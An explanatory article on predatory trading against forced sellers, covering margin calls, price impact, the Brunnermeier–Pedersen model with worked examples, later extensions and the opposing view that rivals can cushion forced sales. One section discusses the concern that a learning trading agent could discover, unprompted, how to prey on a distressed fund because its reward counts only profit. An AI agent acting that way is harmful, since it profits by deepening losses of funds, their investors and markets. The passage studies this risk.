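# Predatory trading by learning agents: profiting from forced sellers in financial markets

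## Forced selling, price impact and trading agents that learn

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) defines predatory trading as trading that induces or exploits another investor's need to reduce a position, and gives a mathematical model of why it can be profitable. In the typical case, a fund has to sell a large holding quickly, and its selling will push the price down. A rival who knows this, called the predator, sells before or alongside the fund, then buys back at a lower price and keeps the difference. The fund, known as the forced seller or distressed trader, gets less for its holding than it would have without the rival's selling.

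The practice has drawn new attention because some trading programs now work out their own strategies by trial and error. Regulators and economists ask whether such a program might learn to prey on a fund in difficulty without being told to, because doing so makes money. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, raises a closely related worry in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), that an adaptive program may learn that it can profit by trading ahead of a large institution's orders.

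### How a willing holder becomes a forced seller

Large investors often buy with borrowed money. A hedge fund (a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy clients) might borrow $80 for every $20 of its own, which gives it a position five times its capital, or a leverage of five. A 1% rise or fall in the asset's price then raises or lowers the fund's capital by 5%. The lender holds the asset as collateral, which it may sell if the fund fails to repay, and it wants the collateral's value to stay well above the loan. The difference between the two is called the margin. When the margin gets too small, the lender makes a margin call, which means the fund must add cash or repay part of the loan, often within a day.

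Suppose a fund holds one million shares at $100 each, bought with an $80 million loan and $20 million of its own money, its equity. The lender requires equity of at least 20% of the position's value. If the share price falls 5%, the position is worth $95 million and the fund still owes $80 million, so its equity drops to $15 million, or 15.8% of the position. The fund could meet the requirement by paying the lender $4 million in cash. If it has no spare cash, it has to sell shares. Equity of $15 million supports a position of only $75 million, so the fund must sell $20 million of shares, more than a fifth of its holding.

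| | At the start | After a 5% price fall | After the sale, if the price holds | After the sale, if the sale moves the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $100 | $95 | $95 | $92.89 |
| Shares held | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 789,474 | 789,474 |
| Value of position | $100.0m | $95.0m | $75.0m | $73.3m |
| Loan | $80.0m | $80.0m | $60.0m | $60.2m |
| Equity | $20.0m | $15.0m | $15.0m | $13.1m |
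| Equity as share of position | 20.0% | 15.8% | 20.0% | 17.9% |

The last column assumes that the price drops by $1 for every 100,000 shares the fund sells. The fund then raises less cash than it planned, its remaining shares lose value, and it fails the lender's test a second time. It must now sell about another $7.8 million of shares, even though its managers haven't changed their opinion of them and may think they are a bargain at $93.

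Brunnermeier and Pedersen list several causes of forced selling besides margin calls. Some traders follow stop-loss rules, which require a sale once the price falls to a set level. Some institutions have to sell bonds that a rating agency has downgraded. A fund whose clients withdraw their money must find cash to pay them. Traders can also be forced to buy, as when someone who has borrowed shares and sold them has to buy them back quickly because the price has risen or the lender wants them returned (a "short squeeze"). In all these cases a rule or a contract requires the trade, and outsiders may know the rule. For instance, the bank that finances a fund can see a margin call coming before anyone else does.

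Central banks are currently concerned about forced selling. The Bank of England concluded in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that hedge funds cutting their leverage had amplified the moves in UK government bond yields after conflict broke out in the Middle East. In November the Bank cited market intelligence that similar selling had contributed to a rise in French yields. Yields rise when bond prices fall. Neither finding implies that anyone preyed on the sellers.

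### Price impact, and who takes the other side

The buyers of the forced seller's shares may be pension funds and individuals who hold for the long term, market makers who quote prices all day and hold stock briefly, or other hedge funds with capital to spare. Few of them were planning to buy that afternoon, so the seller has to offer a lower price to attract them. Economists call the resulting change in price the price impact, and write the change per share traded as λ. In the example above, λ is $0.00001, so the fund's sale of 210,526 shares lowers the price by $2.11.

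Buyers want a discount for several reasons. Holding more of one asset exposes them to more risk. Some assets, such as complicated derivatives, are unfamiliar to most investors. Buyers may also suspect that the seller has bad news that they lack. The discount also depends on how quickly the seller must sell, because not every potential buyer is watching the market. In markets without a central exchange, dealers have to call their customers, and a seller with a week can reach many more of them than a seller with an hour.

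The price may recover afterwards because a forced sale carries no news about the asset. If the company's expected profits have not changed, the seller accepted a discount to sell quickly, and that discount fades as more buyers arrive. A price that falls below the level at which it later settles has overshot. If the shares drop from $95 to $91 during the sale and settle at $94, the overshooting is $3. Recovery is not guaranteed, though, because the fall that set off the margin call may have reflected bad news. While the selling lasts, nobody can tell precisely how much of the decline is due to news and how much to price impact.

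Anyone who buys near the bottom can make that $3 as profit. A trader can buy from the forced seller, which props the price up. Or the trader can sell first, which pushes the price down further, and buy later. Much of the disagreement about predatory trading is about which of these a rival with money to spare will choose.

### Trades that resemble one another

Suppose traders hear that the fund must sell its 210,526 shares by the close of trading. They might respond with various kinds of trade, which people often confuse.

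*Predatory trading*, in this setting, means exploiting the fund's forced sale, for example by selling at $95 alongside the fund and buying back at $91 when it has finished. *Front-running* means trading ahead of a client's order in breach of a duty to that client, for example when the fund's own broker receives the sell order and sells shares from its own account before carrying it out. *Anticipatory trading* means trading ahead of orders that the trader has lawfully inferred, with no duty to whoever is placing them. AFM describes an algorithm that detects an institution's steady buying and buys first, so the institution pays more.

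*Ordinary short selling* means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. It doesn't require another investor to be in trouble; the seller may just doubt the company's accounts. A *fire sale* is many forced sales at once, as when twenty funds own the same shares on similar loan terms and all get margin calls on the same afternoon. It can happen without a predator. *Market manipulation* is conduct that the law forbids because it creates a false or artificial price or a misleading impression of supply or demand. The AFM gives the example of spoofing, in which a trader who wants to sell places buy orders only to make demand look strong, then sells to the people who are misled.

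The categories overlap. Anticipatory trading becomes predatory when the order the trader has inferred is forced. A short seller who picks shares because a weak fund owns them is also a predator. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish predation from manipulation by the source of the profit. A predator profits from the price impact of the victim's trades rather than its own. They accept that the two partly overlap, and the distinction is hardest to draw when the predator's own selling triggers the margin call. Economists, including these two, also tend to use "front-running" loosely for any trading ahead of someone else, whether or not it breaches a duty.

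### How a trading program learns

A conventional trading algorithm follows rules that a person wrote, such as "sell 2% of the order every five minutes, and pause if the price drops by more than 1%". If such a program preys on a distressed fund, someone designed it to. A learning agent starts with a goal and a set of permitted actions, and finds its own strategy through reinforcement learning, which means learning from the rewards that follow its actions.

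The *state* is the information the trading agent can observe, such as the current price, the number of shares it holds and how heavy selling has been in the last minute. The *action* is its next move, such as buying 1,000 shares, selling 1,000 or waiting. The *reward* is the resulting profit or loss, after costs. *Exploration* means sometimes making a random move instead of the one with the best record, so that the agent can discover whether a neglected move earns more. Designers usually reduce exploration as training goes on. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future profit counts today. At 0.95, a dollar earned one step from now counts as 95 cents.

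Q-learning is a common way of putting this into practice. As Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains, the agent keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action, and each entry estimates the payoff to expect from taking that action in that state. After every move the agent revises one entry. The standard formula is:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

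Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward and s′ the next state. The last term is the highest value in the table for any action a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets relative to the old estimate.

A numerical example shows why the discount factor, γ, matters. The agent sees heavy selling, and its table gives "sell" a value of 10. It sells, loses 5 in trading costs, and reaches a state where the best available action has a value of 40. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.95, the bracket comes to −5 + 38 = 33, and the entry for "sell" rises from 10 to 12.3, even though the sale itself lost money. With γ at zero, the entry would have fallen to 8.5. The gains from predatory trading are also delayed, since the predator sells first and profits only when it buys back. The formula doesn't account for who bears the loss on the other side, or whether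 the trade is lawful, unless the designer builds that into the reward or the permitted actions.

Real markets have far too many states for a table, so practical systems often apply the same logic but use a neural network to estimate the values.

Trading agents can also be built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer describes the market and the task in words, and the model replies with a decision. Such an agent doesn't need to discover predatory trading through trial and error, because its training text very probably includes accounts of the practice (and of the laws against manipulation). Its behavior depends heavily on its instructions and earlier training. These agents overlap with learning agents, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models.

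### What trading firms use today

The published evidence suggests that firms use learning agents for narrow tasks under human supervision. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the industry body the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), collects accounts from practitioners. They most often use AI to supply inputs, such as forecasts of price or trading volume, to larger systems that do the trading. In an illustrative case, a currency dealer uses reinforcement learning to improve the execution of orders and to adjust the prices it offers clients. Separate automated limits on price and order size restrict what the program can send to the market. FMSB found no trading system running with full autonomy and no generative AI placing trades directly. AFM similarly reports that market makers use self-learning models to forecast short-term prices and order flow, that brokers use them to split up and route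 large orders, and that fully autonomous trading agents are not widespread.

Survey figures also indicate that autonomous trading and execution remain limited, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of the industry, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times story, 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. The summary also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

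These numbers deserve some caution because about 100 firms completed the whole UK questionnaire, and they were describing themselves. Firms asked about "AI agents" probably thought of language-model assistants, and if so, their answers would miss reinforcement-learning components inside execution algorithms, like the one in FMSB's example. The two technologies are not equally common. Respondents to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), who come from across finance and not just from trading, reported wider use of agentic AI than of reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot check any of this against market data because, as Goldstein points out, no available data show which traders rely on which algorithms.

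Nor is the present caution sure to last. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly". (The evidence cited for the first half of that statement was FMSB's review, so it is not independent confirmation.)

### What people disagree about

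Predation is profitable if the price keeps falling after the predator sells and recovers after the predator buys back. But a rival can profit from the same recovery by buying from the forced seller, and if enough rivals do so, the price hardly falls and the predator loses money.

Large forced sales are rare, so an agent that learns only from live trading might see too few to discover the strategy. An agent that trains in a simulator can see thousands, provided the simulator includes them.

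It is hard to say whether predatory trading is unlawful. The predator makes real sales at real prices, which is not what most people mean by manipulation. Where the law depends on intent, it is unclear what would count as the intent of a program that has only ever updated estimates of profit.

Keeping a fund's troubles secret protects it from predatory traders, but also keeps away buyers who might have supported the price when it sold.

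## Why exploiting a forced seller pays: the Brunnermeier–Pedersen model

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a predator profits from the price impact of the victim's trades. The predator's own selling pushes the price down and its buying pushes it back up, so these trades alone would earn nothing. An example with two traders and a few shares shows how this works.

### The traders and the price

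The model has a single risky asset with S shares. Each share pays an uncertain amount, with expected value μ, on a fixed future date. Two groups of investors hold the shares.

*Strategic traders*, such as hedge funds and banks' own trading desks, are large enough to move the price, and they account for this when they trade. They care only about expected profit. Each has a position limit, x̄, that represents limited capital or an internal risk limit. Even if they all reached this limit, they couldn't hold all the shares between them. Without limits, they would buy until the price reached μ and hold it there, so a forced sale would have no effect.

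*Long-term investors*, such as pension funds and individuals, hold the rest. At price p they want (μ − p)/λ shares in total, so they accept more shares only at a lower price. They respond to the current price alone and don't try to profit from price swings, because they lack the information, skill or time to predict them.

If the strategic traders hold X shares between them, the long-term investors must hold the other S − X. The price at which they are willing to do so is

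p = μ − λ(S − X)

Each share the strategic traders buy or sell moves the price by λ, and the effect lasts until someone trades in the other direction.

The model also limits the strategic traders, as a group, to trading A shares per unit of time at the going price. Trading faster incurs an extra cost, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen set so high that nobody does it. The limit reflects how quickly new orders arrive on an exchange, or how quickly dealers can call their customers.

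At some point, one or more strategic traders fall into distress and must sell everything they own. The other strategic traders immediately learn who is in distress.

### Why a rival sells first and buys later

A healthy strategic trader wants to end up at its position limit, because the shares cost less than their expected payoff. It only has to decide when to trade. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the trader's own price impact drops out of this decision, since the trader moves the price down and back up along the same demand curve. The trader's problem reduces to making the following as small as possible:

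∫ a(t) × X₋ᵢ(t) dt

Here a(t) is the trader's rate of buying (negative when it sells) and X₋ᵢ(t) is the total number of shares the other strategic traders hold. The trader does best by selling while the others' large holdings keep the price up and buying once they hold little.

A forced sale lowers the value of other traders' holdings. A lone rival therefore sells for as long as the forced seller is selling, and then buys. It would prefer to sell first, but both start at the same moment and can trade equally fast, so they sell at the same time. The rival keeps selling after the price has dropped below the level at which it will eventually settle, because the rest of the forced sale will push the price lower still.

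### A worked example

In the example Brunnermeier and Pedersen use in both their paper and their slides, two strategic traders hold 8 shares each and can hold at most 10 each. There are 40 shares in total, μ is 140 and λ is 1, so the price starts at 140 − (40 − 16) = 116. One trader must then sell its 8 shares. The other will end up with 10 shares whatever it does in the meantime, so the price will settle at 140 − (40 − 10) = 110.

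The rival might wait until the forced sale ends and then buy 2 shares. It might sell its 8 shares during the sale and buy 10 afterwards. Or it might help the seller by buying 2 shares during the sale. The table assumes that the rival spreads its trades evenly over the forced sale.

| | Rival waits | Rival sells 8 | Rival buys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price when the forced sale ends | 108 | 100 | 110 |
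| Forced seller's average price | 112 | 108 | 113 |
| Forced seller receives | 896 | 864 | 904 |
| Rival receives from its own sales | 0 | 864 | 0 |
| Rival pays for its purchases | 218 | 1,050 | 226 |
| Rival's net cost of reaching 10 shares | 218 | 186 | 226 |
| Rival's result compared with waiting | – | 32 better | 8 worse |

With a speed limit of 20 shares per unit of time, each trader sells at a rate of 10, and both finish selling after 0.8 units of time. The predator then trades alone and needs another 0.5 units of time to buy 10 shares. Its buying lifts the price from 100 to 110, so the earlier fall overshot by 10.

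The predator's gain has a simple formula. Let D be the size of the forced sale, k the number of shares the predator sells alongside it, and p₀ the starting price. Together they sell D + k shares, so the predator's average selling price is

p₀ − λ(D + k)/2

The price is then at p₀ − λ(D + k), and the predator's first k purchases raise it by λk. Its average price for buying them back is

p₀ − λD − λk/2

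The difference is λD/2 per share, which gives a total gain of

λ × D × k / 2

In the example, the profit is 1 × 8 × 8 / 2 = 32. Buying 2 shares during the sale counts as selling −2, and the formula gives the loss of 8. The predator's own sales affect both averages equally and cancel, so the profit per share depends only on the size of the forced sale and on how illiquid the market is.

The 32 comes from the forced seller, whose proceeds fall from 896 to 864. The long-term investors as a group neither gain nor lose, because they buy shares as the price falls from 110 to 100 and sell them at the same prices as it recovers. For the forced seller, the market is half as liquid as usual, because the price drops by 2 instead of 1 for every share it sells. A fund that estimated its selling costs from ordinary days would wrongly expect 896. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish three values of such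 a holding: the paper value at the current price (928 here), the value in a secret sale (896) and the value in a sale with predators present (864).

The predator gains most from its early sales. If it sells at full speed from the start, its first share adds 7.50 to the gain and its eighth only 0.50, since it sells the eighth at an average of 101 and could buy it back at 100.50. If the predator could sell all 8 before the forced seller began, the gain would double to 64 and the forced seller would receive only 832. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest this might happen because the forced seller delays in the hope that prices recover, because it doesn't realise that its own investment bank is trading against it, or because the predator is faster.

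Halfway through, the strategy looks unprofitable because the predator has been selling into a falling market and any shares it still owns are losing value on paper. It recovers the money only after the forced seller has finished selling.

### When several rivals compete

A lone predator can take its time buying back. With several predators, each wants to buy before the others push the price up. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that they all sell at first, then start buying back before the forced sale ends. Each predator starts buying when the combined holdings of all other traders have fallen to their final level. From then on, the other predators' purchases exactly offset the forced sales, so a predator gains nothing by waiting longer.

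The predators cannot start buying any earlier. If they all began when the price first reached the level where it finally settles, one of them could wait until the remaining forced sales had lowered the price, then buy more cheaply.

With I strategic traders, of whom I_d are in distress, the price overshoots by λ × x̄ × I_d / (I − 1). Brunnermeier and Pedersen compare markets with 3, 9 and 27 traders. In each market a third of the traders are in distress, the traders together hold 16 shares, and their limits add up to 20.

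| Strategic traders | Forced sellers | Predators | Lowest price | Price at the end of the sale | Overshooting | Forced sellers' average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 110.00 | 113.33 | 3.33 | 112.17 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 112.50 | 113.33 | 0.83 | 113.21 |
| 27 | 9 | 18 | 113.08 | 113.33 | 0.26 | 113.45 |

As the number of predators grows, overshooting shrinks towards zero and the forced sellers do better. In a secret sale they would receive an average of 113.33. Brunnermeier and Pedersen prove that forced sellers do worse than this even with infinitely many predators, provided the traders were close enough to their limits beforehand. The proof requires traders to hold at least about 82% of their limits. In this example they hold 80%, so the forced sellers in the bottom row do slightly better than in a secret sale.

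Predators could earn more by acting together. If the two predators in the three-trader market agreed to keep selling until the forced seller had finished, the price would fall to 100 before recovering to 113.33, and the forced seller would receive an average price of only 108. Each predator would be about 11 better off than under competition. Brunnermeier and Pedersen rule out such an unspoken agreement in their model because traders cannot see each other's trades. They add that if traders could observe or infer each other's trades, they might sustain the agreement by punishing anyone who bought back early.

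Competition can eliminate predation. Suppose three traders hold 4 shares each and have a limit of 10, and one of them must sell. The other two have room for 12 more shares, but only 4 are for sale. Each healthy trader sees that the other two traders, including the seller, now hold 8 shares between them and will soon hold 10, so it expects the price to rise and buys immediately. With the same values of μ, λ and S as before, the price climbs from 112 to 120 during the forced sale. The seller therefore gains from announcing its order in advance, which is known as sunshine trading. If each trader starts with 8 shares instead, the incentive to buy reverses because the others' holdings will fall from 16 to 10, and an announcement would attract predators. In general, rivals buy at once if each trader's initial holding is below the fraction (I_p − 1)/(I − 1) of its limit, where I_p is the number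 of healthy traders. This fraction is zero for a lone rival, so it always preys.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that traders will choose to keep too little capacity in reserve. If there were always enough to absorb a forced sale, the price would rise whether or not anyone failed, and every trader would regret not having bought more earlier. Traders will hold capacity back only if they can profit from it in a crisis, so crises must sometimes occur. With three traders and a 10% chance that one of them will fail, each initially holds about 97% of its limit, or 95% if a failing trader's position becomes public, well above the 50% at which predation begins. In *Financially Constrained Strategic Arbitrage* (2020), a later model in which traders may have to sell when their losses exceed their capital, the risk of predation also makes all traders invest less.

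### Pushing a rival into distress

So far the forced seller has been in trouble from the start, but a predator can also cause the trouble. Brunnermeier and Pedersen extend the model so that a trader must liquidate if its wealth falls to a set threshold, as it might under a margin agreement.

In the two-trader example, suppose the fund bought its 8 shares, now worth 928, partly with a loan of 800. Its equity is 128, and it must sell everything if that halves to 64. It has no money to buy more shares. Its rival sells 8 shares for 896, which lowers the price to 108. The fund's shares are now worth 864 and its equity is 64, so it has to sell, and the price drops to 100. The rival buys its 8 shares back for 832, a profit of 64. The fund receives 832, repays its loan and has 32 left.

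If the threshold had been 60, the fund would have held on, and the rival would have bought back its shares for the same 896 and made nothing. The attempt costs the rival nothing in the model, but in a real market it would pay trading costs and risk good news arriving after it had sold its shares. A fund that foresees the attack starts selling immediately, and in this example it would receive 864. Before 1933, groups of traders in the United States made similar attacks, known as bear raids, in which they picked stocks that others had bought on margin and sold them short to set off margin calls.

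Nicolai and Risteska analyse a similar opportunity in markets where recent prices determine how large a position other traders may hold. A trader can move prices to tighten these limits, then trade against the sales that follow.

Banks have a further weakness, because short-term lenders may withdraw their money when a bank's share price falls. Brunnermeier and Oehmke (2013), in *Predatory Short Selling*, assume that these lenders won't let debt exceed a certain fraction of debt plus the market value of the bank's shares. If that limit is 92%, a bank with debt of 90 and shares worth 10 breaches it when short sellers drive the shares down by 22%. The bank must then sell long-term loans at a discount to repay its lenders. The short selling has therefore caused a real loss that lowers the value of the shares, so the short sellers can buy them back without losing money.

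A well-capitalised bank is safe from the attack. A weaker one is "vulnerable", which means that it survives if few people sell short and fails if many do, and either outcome is self-consistent. Liquidation is the only stable outcome for a still weaker bank, which Brunnermeier and Oehmke call "doomed". One large short seller, or many small ones who can coordinate, can bring down vulnerable banks. A large investor willing to buy the shares has the opposite effect.

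### How one failure leads to others

Every strategic trader in the original model owns the same asset, so a forced sale and the predation on it lower everyone's wealth. A trader needs more wealth to survive when more traders are going to fail, because additional failures mean more forced sales and leave fewer predators, who compete less and sell for longer.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen illustrate this with six traders, A to F. A would fail if there were going to be two failures in the market, B if there were going to be three, and C if there were going to be four. E and F are strong. At first nobody is in distress. Then D suffers a loss elsewhere and has to sell. If the traders expect only D to fail, the predators sell briefly and A, B and C survive. If they expect four failures, the predators sell for longer, the price falls further, and A, B, C and D all fail. The traders' finances are the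 same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from their expectations.

A second loss can remove the uncertainty. If E also has to sell, there are at least two failures, which is enough to make A fail. Three failures are enough to make B fail, and B's failure then makes C fail.

Forced selling can also spread to unrelated markets. A fund that loses heavily on one investment has to cut its other positions, and predators can sell ahead of it in each market. Prices then fall together because the same fund owned the assets, even if nothing else connects them. The price of a hedge can also move the wrong way, so a fund that looks well protected based on past correlations may not be. Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue this informally but do not prove it, since their model contains only one asset.

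### Why a fund in trouble may not ask for help

A fund that is short of cash could borrow to get through a bad week, but asking for a loan reveals the shortage to potential lenders. Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, complained that banks it approached for money traded against it.

*Predatory Trading and Credit Freeze* (La'O, 2013) drops Brunnermeier and Pedersen's assumption that the predator knows who is in distress. Its predator sees only whether the other trader looks for a loan, not how much cash that trader has, and then decides whether to attack. If it attacks, both traders sell as fast as they can until one of them reaches its minimum wealth and has to liquidate. A predator that attacks too strong a trader is therefore forced to liquidate itself.

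The trader being watched may be weak, middling or strong. A weak trader cannot survive without a loan, so it always looks for one, while a strong trader doesn't need one. A middling trader's choice depends on whether looking for a loan would provoke an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 60% chance of surviving the coming months without a loan and a 90% chance with one. If there were no predator, it would borrow. Now suppose a predator attacks anyone who looks for a loan, and the trader has a 50% chance of raising enough money to withstand the attack. Its chance of surviving both the attack and the following months is 50% × 90% = 45%. This is less than 60%, so it does better not to look for a loan.

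Whether the predator attacks depends on which traders it expects to seek loans. Suppose a weak trader has a 20% chance of borrowing enough to win. If only weak traders seek loans, the predator wins four fights for every one it loses, so it attacks when the gain from a win is more than a quarter of the loss from a defeat. If middling traders also seek loans, the predator wins less often and attacks only when the gain is more than about 54% of the loss.

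La'O finds three possible outcomes:

- The middling trader stays silent, and the predator attacks anyone who looks for a loan.
- The middling trader is so likely to fail without money that it looks for a loan even though the predator will attack.
- Both weak and middling traders look for loans, and the predator leaves them alone because too many of them could win.

With the numbers above, only the silent outcome is possible if the gain is more than 54% of the loss, and only the peaceful outcome is possible if it is below 25%. In between, either can occur. When middling traders stay silent, borrowers look weak. This encourages attacks, which give the middling traders a reason to stay silent.

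La'O applies the model to the Term Auction Facility, through which the US Federal Reserve auctioned loans to banks from December 2007. Banks had been reluctant to use the Fed's ordinary lending facility, the discount window, for fear of appearing weak. In the model, middling traders need smaller loans than weak ones and can afford to bid a higher interest rate. If the Fed offers a moderate amount of money, the middling traders win the auction, and predators leave them alone because winning is evidence of strength. But if weak traders had been safe because predators couldn't tell them from middling ones, the auction reveals which traders are weak and exposes them to attack.

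La'O cites an estimate that at the height of the crisis banks paid at least 0.37 percentage points more to borrow at the auctions than at the discount window. They evidently paid this premium to avoid some kind of stigma. But a bank has just as much reason to hide weakness from its depositors and lenders as from predatory traders, so the premium doesn't show that banks feared predatory traders in particular.

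### What the result depends on

**The predator knows that the sale is coming.** If it is wrong, and the supposedly distressed fund is healthy and buys 2 shares, a predator that has sold 8 shares in the meantime ends up 8 worse off than if it had waited. Since it gains 32 when it is right, it needs to be right more than 20% of the time. Trading costs raise this threshold. Preying takes 16 extra trades in the example (8 sales and 8 purchases), so a cost of 2 per share would cancel the gain of 32. At that cost the predator would do better to sell only its first 4 shares, at full speed, which earns 24 before trading costs of 16. When the sale is certain, some predation pays as long as the forced sale moves the price by more than twice the cost of trading one share, which makes large positions in thinly traded assets the natural targets.

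**There are few large traders, and they have little room to buy.** The price overshoots less when there are more predators, and predators with ample room to buy become buyers. But the number of traders matters less when the forced order grows as the price moves. Zhao (2026), in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, studies funds that promise a multiple of a share's daily return. A fund promising double the return might hold shares worth 200, funded by 100 from investors and 100 of debt. If the share price falls 10%, the shares are worth 180 and the investors' money falls to 80. To get back to a multiple of two, the fund must sell shares worth 20 by the close.

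Anyone can calculate that order during the day. Traders who sell early push the price down further, which enlarges the order, and they buy back at the close when the fund has to sell. Zhao finds that this strategy is profitable only if the fund's orders are large relative to the market that absorbs them. Even if each trader is too small to move the price alone and is only selling ahead of a predictable order, together they prey on the fund. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, by contrast, a predator can cause a forced sale but cannot make it bigger than the victim's holding.

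**Outside buyers are slow.** The long-term investors never notice that the price is below the level at which it will settle. If some of them did, they would buy at 105 to sell at 110, and the price wouldn't fall to 100. *Predatory Trading in a Rational Market* (Fardeau, 2022) examines whether the rest of the market reduces the effects of predation or worsens them. It could worsen them because investors who expect a fire sale may prefer to sell before it happens.

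Bringing the outside buyers together in an auction reduces overshooting but may not raise the forced seller's proceeds. Brunnermeier and Pedersen consider halting trade and holding an auction in which everybody can take part and all orders trade at one price. Predators can no longer sell at successively lower prices along the demand curve, so they don't sell at all. In the two-trader example, the predator stays out of the auction, the shares sell at 108, and the price then rises to 110, so overshooting drops from 10 to 2. But the forced seller receives 8 × 108 = 864, the same as when the predator sold alongside it. The 32 that the predator would have made goes to the long-term investors, who now buy every share at the lowest price.

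In the model, price impact lasts, so the predator's own sales cost it nothing because the price they push down stays down until it buys back. In *Optimal Execution in a Multiplayer Model of Transient Price Impact* (2016), where each trade's effect on the price fades with time, additional rivals generally reduce overshooting.

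## The opposing view: rival traders often cushion a forced sale

In the 8-share example, the price stays down until someone buys the shares back. If the price instead partly recovers as soon as the selling stops, a rival can profit by buying from the forced seller, and the seller may then get a better price than if it had sold in secret.

### Announcing the sale

Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, study investors who announce the size of their orders in advance. The announcement can help the seller because it signals that the order carries no private information and brings buyers and sellers to the market at the same time.

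Suppose four investors each want to sell a share that most people value at $100. Two of them have learned that it is worth only $90, and the other two just need cash. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $95. If one of the investors who need cash can prove it, buyers will pay that investor close to $100. Two of the three remaining sellers know the share is worth $90, so the price for all three drops to $93.33. Admati and Pfleiderer find that announcing an order typically lowers the announcer's trading costs, while its effect on other traders is ambiguous.

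The condition for the information benefit is

E(v | D) = E(v)

where v is the asset's eventual payoff and D is the size of the announced sale. In words, news of the order must not change anyone's estimate of what the asset is worth. A fund that can show its margin call meets this condition fairly well, because a lender's demand caused the sale. It is less convincing if it can choose which assets to sell, since it may be getting rid of the ones it likes least.

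Cespa and Vives (2025) show in *Market opacity and fragility* that a lack of transparency also discourages traders other than the regular dealers from supplying liquidity. A small shortage of buyers can then grow into a steep sell-off, as in a flash crash. In their model, total welfare rises if traders can see more of the order flow or if more dealers are always in the market.

An announcement also reaches rivals large enough to move the price, however, and they may decide to sell.

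### When rivals buy and when they prey

Schoeneborn and Schied (2007), in *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity*, model a trader who must sell a large holding in a short time. Rivals know about the sale, have longer to trade, and can choose how to respond. Schöneborn (2008), in *Trade execution in illiquid markets*, gives the solution in detail.

The model separates two kinds of price impact. The lasting impact is λ per share, as before. The temporary impact, written here as η, depends on how fast everyone is selling at that moment and vanishes when they stop. If the large traders have together sold N shares and are selling at speed s, the price is

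p = p₀ − λN − ηs

The forced seller must sell D shares by time T₁. The rivals must return to their original holdings by a later time, T₂.

In Schöneborn's examples, the price starts at 10, the seller has one block to sell, T₁ is 1 and T₂ is 2. A seller without rivals does best to sell at a steady speed. In what Schöneborn calls an elastic market, where λ is 1 and η is 3, the price drops at once to 7, drifts down to 6, and jumps back to 9 when the sale ends, so a rival would like to buy during the sale and sell afterwards. In a plastic market, where λ is 3 and η is 1, the price drops at once to 9, slides to 6 and recovers only to 7, so a rival does better to sell early in the sale and buy back near its end.

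The rivals' own trades then change these prices. The table follows from Schöneborn's formulas.

| | Elastic (λ = 1, η = 3) | Intermediate (λ = 1.8, η = 1) | Plastic (λ = 3, η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's proceeds with no rivals | 6.50 | 8.10 | 7.50 |
| Seller's proceeds with one rival | 7.21 | 8.02 | 6.90 |
| Seller's proceeds with very many rivals | 7.94 | 8.15 | 6.99 |
| One rival's position when the sale ends, as a share of the block | +21% | +3% | −9% |
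| Very many rivals' joint position when the sale ends | +42% | +14% | +5% |

In the elastic market, the seller gains from every additional rival. In the plastic market, a single rival costs the seller 0.60, and a second lowers the proceeds slightly more. Each further rival helps, but the proceeds never get back to 7.50. In the intermediate market, one rival hurts the seller but many help. The lone rival ends up with some of the seller's shares, but still hurts the seller because it sells alongside the seller at first and buys later.

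Extra rivals compete away the profit from preying on the forced seller, so they become buyers instead. Their early sales flatten the price during the forced sale, so the main way left to profit is to buy before the price rebounds.

For a lone rival, the formula changes sign at a simple point. The rival ends the forced sale short of shares if

λT₁/η > 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.1

The lasting price drop from the forced sale (λD) must be more than about twice the temporary drop (ηD/T₁). Below that ratio, the rival ends up with some of the seller's shares.

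The seller's choice between secrecy and an announcement depends on the same two drops. A seller who keeps quiet pays the whole temporary drop on every share, but on average only half the lasting drop, because the first shares go before the price has fallen far. If an announcement attracts very many rivals with unlimited time, the price falls immediately by the full lasting drop and stays there. The seller then pays all of the lasting drop and none of the temporary one. Announcing is better when

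η/λ > T₁/2

that is, when the temporary drop is more than half the lasting drop. A tight deadline makes this more likely, because selling in a hurry raises the temporary drop and patient rivals can spread the sales over a longer period.

Schöneborn points out that earlier models did not allow for this trade-off. In Admati and Pfleiderer's model, announcing a sale always helps if speculators can enter the market at no cost, while in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model it never helps once traders have chosen their positions.

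A rival can reduce overshooting and still leave the seller worse off. In the plastic market, one rival raises the lowest price from 6.00 to 6.10 but cuts the seller's proceeds from 7.50 to 6.90. A seller also can't easily tell which kind of market it is in. Schöneborn cites two studies by Holthausen, Leftwich and Mayers of large trades. In one sample, 75% of the price impact was temporary, and in the other, 85% was permanent.

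### Restraint among traders who meet again

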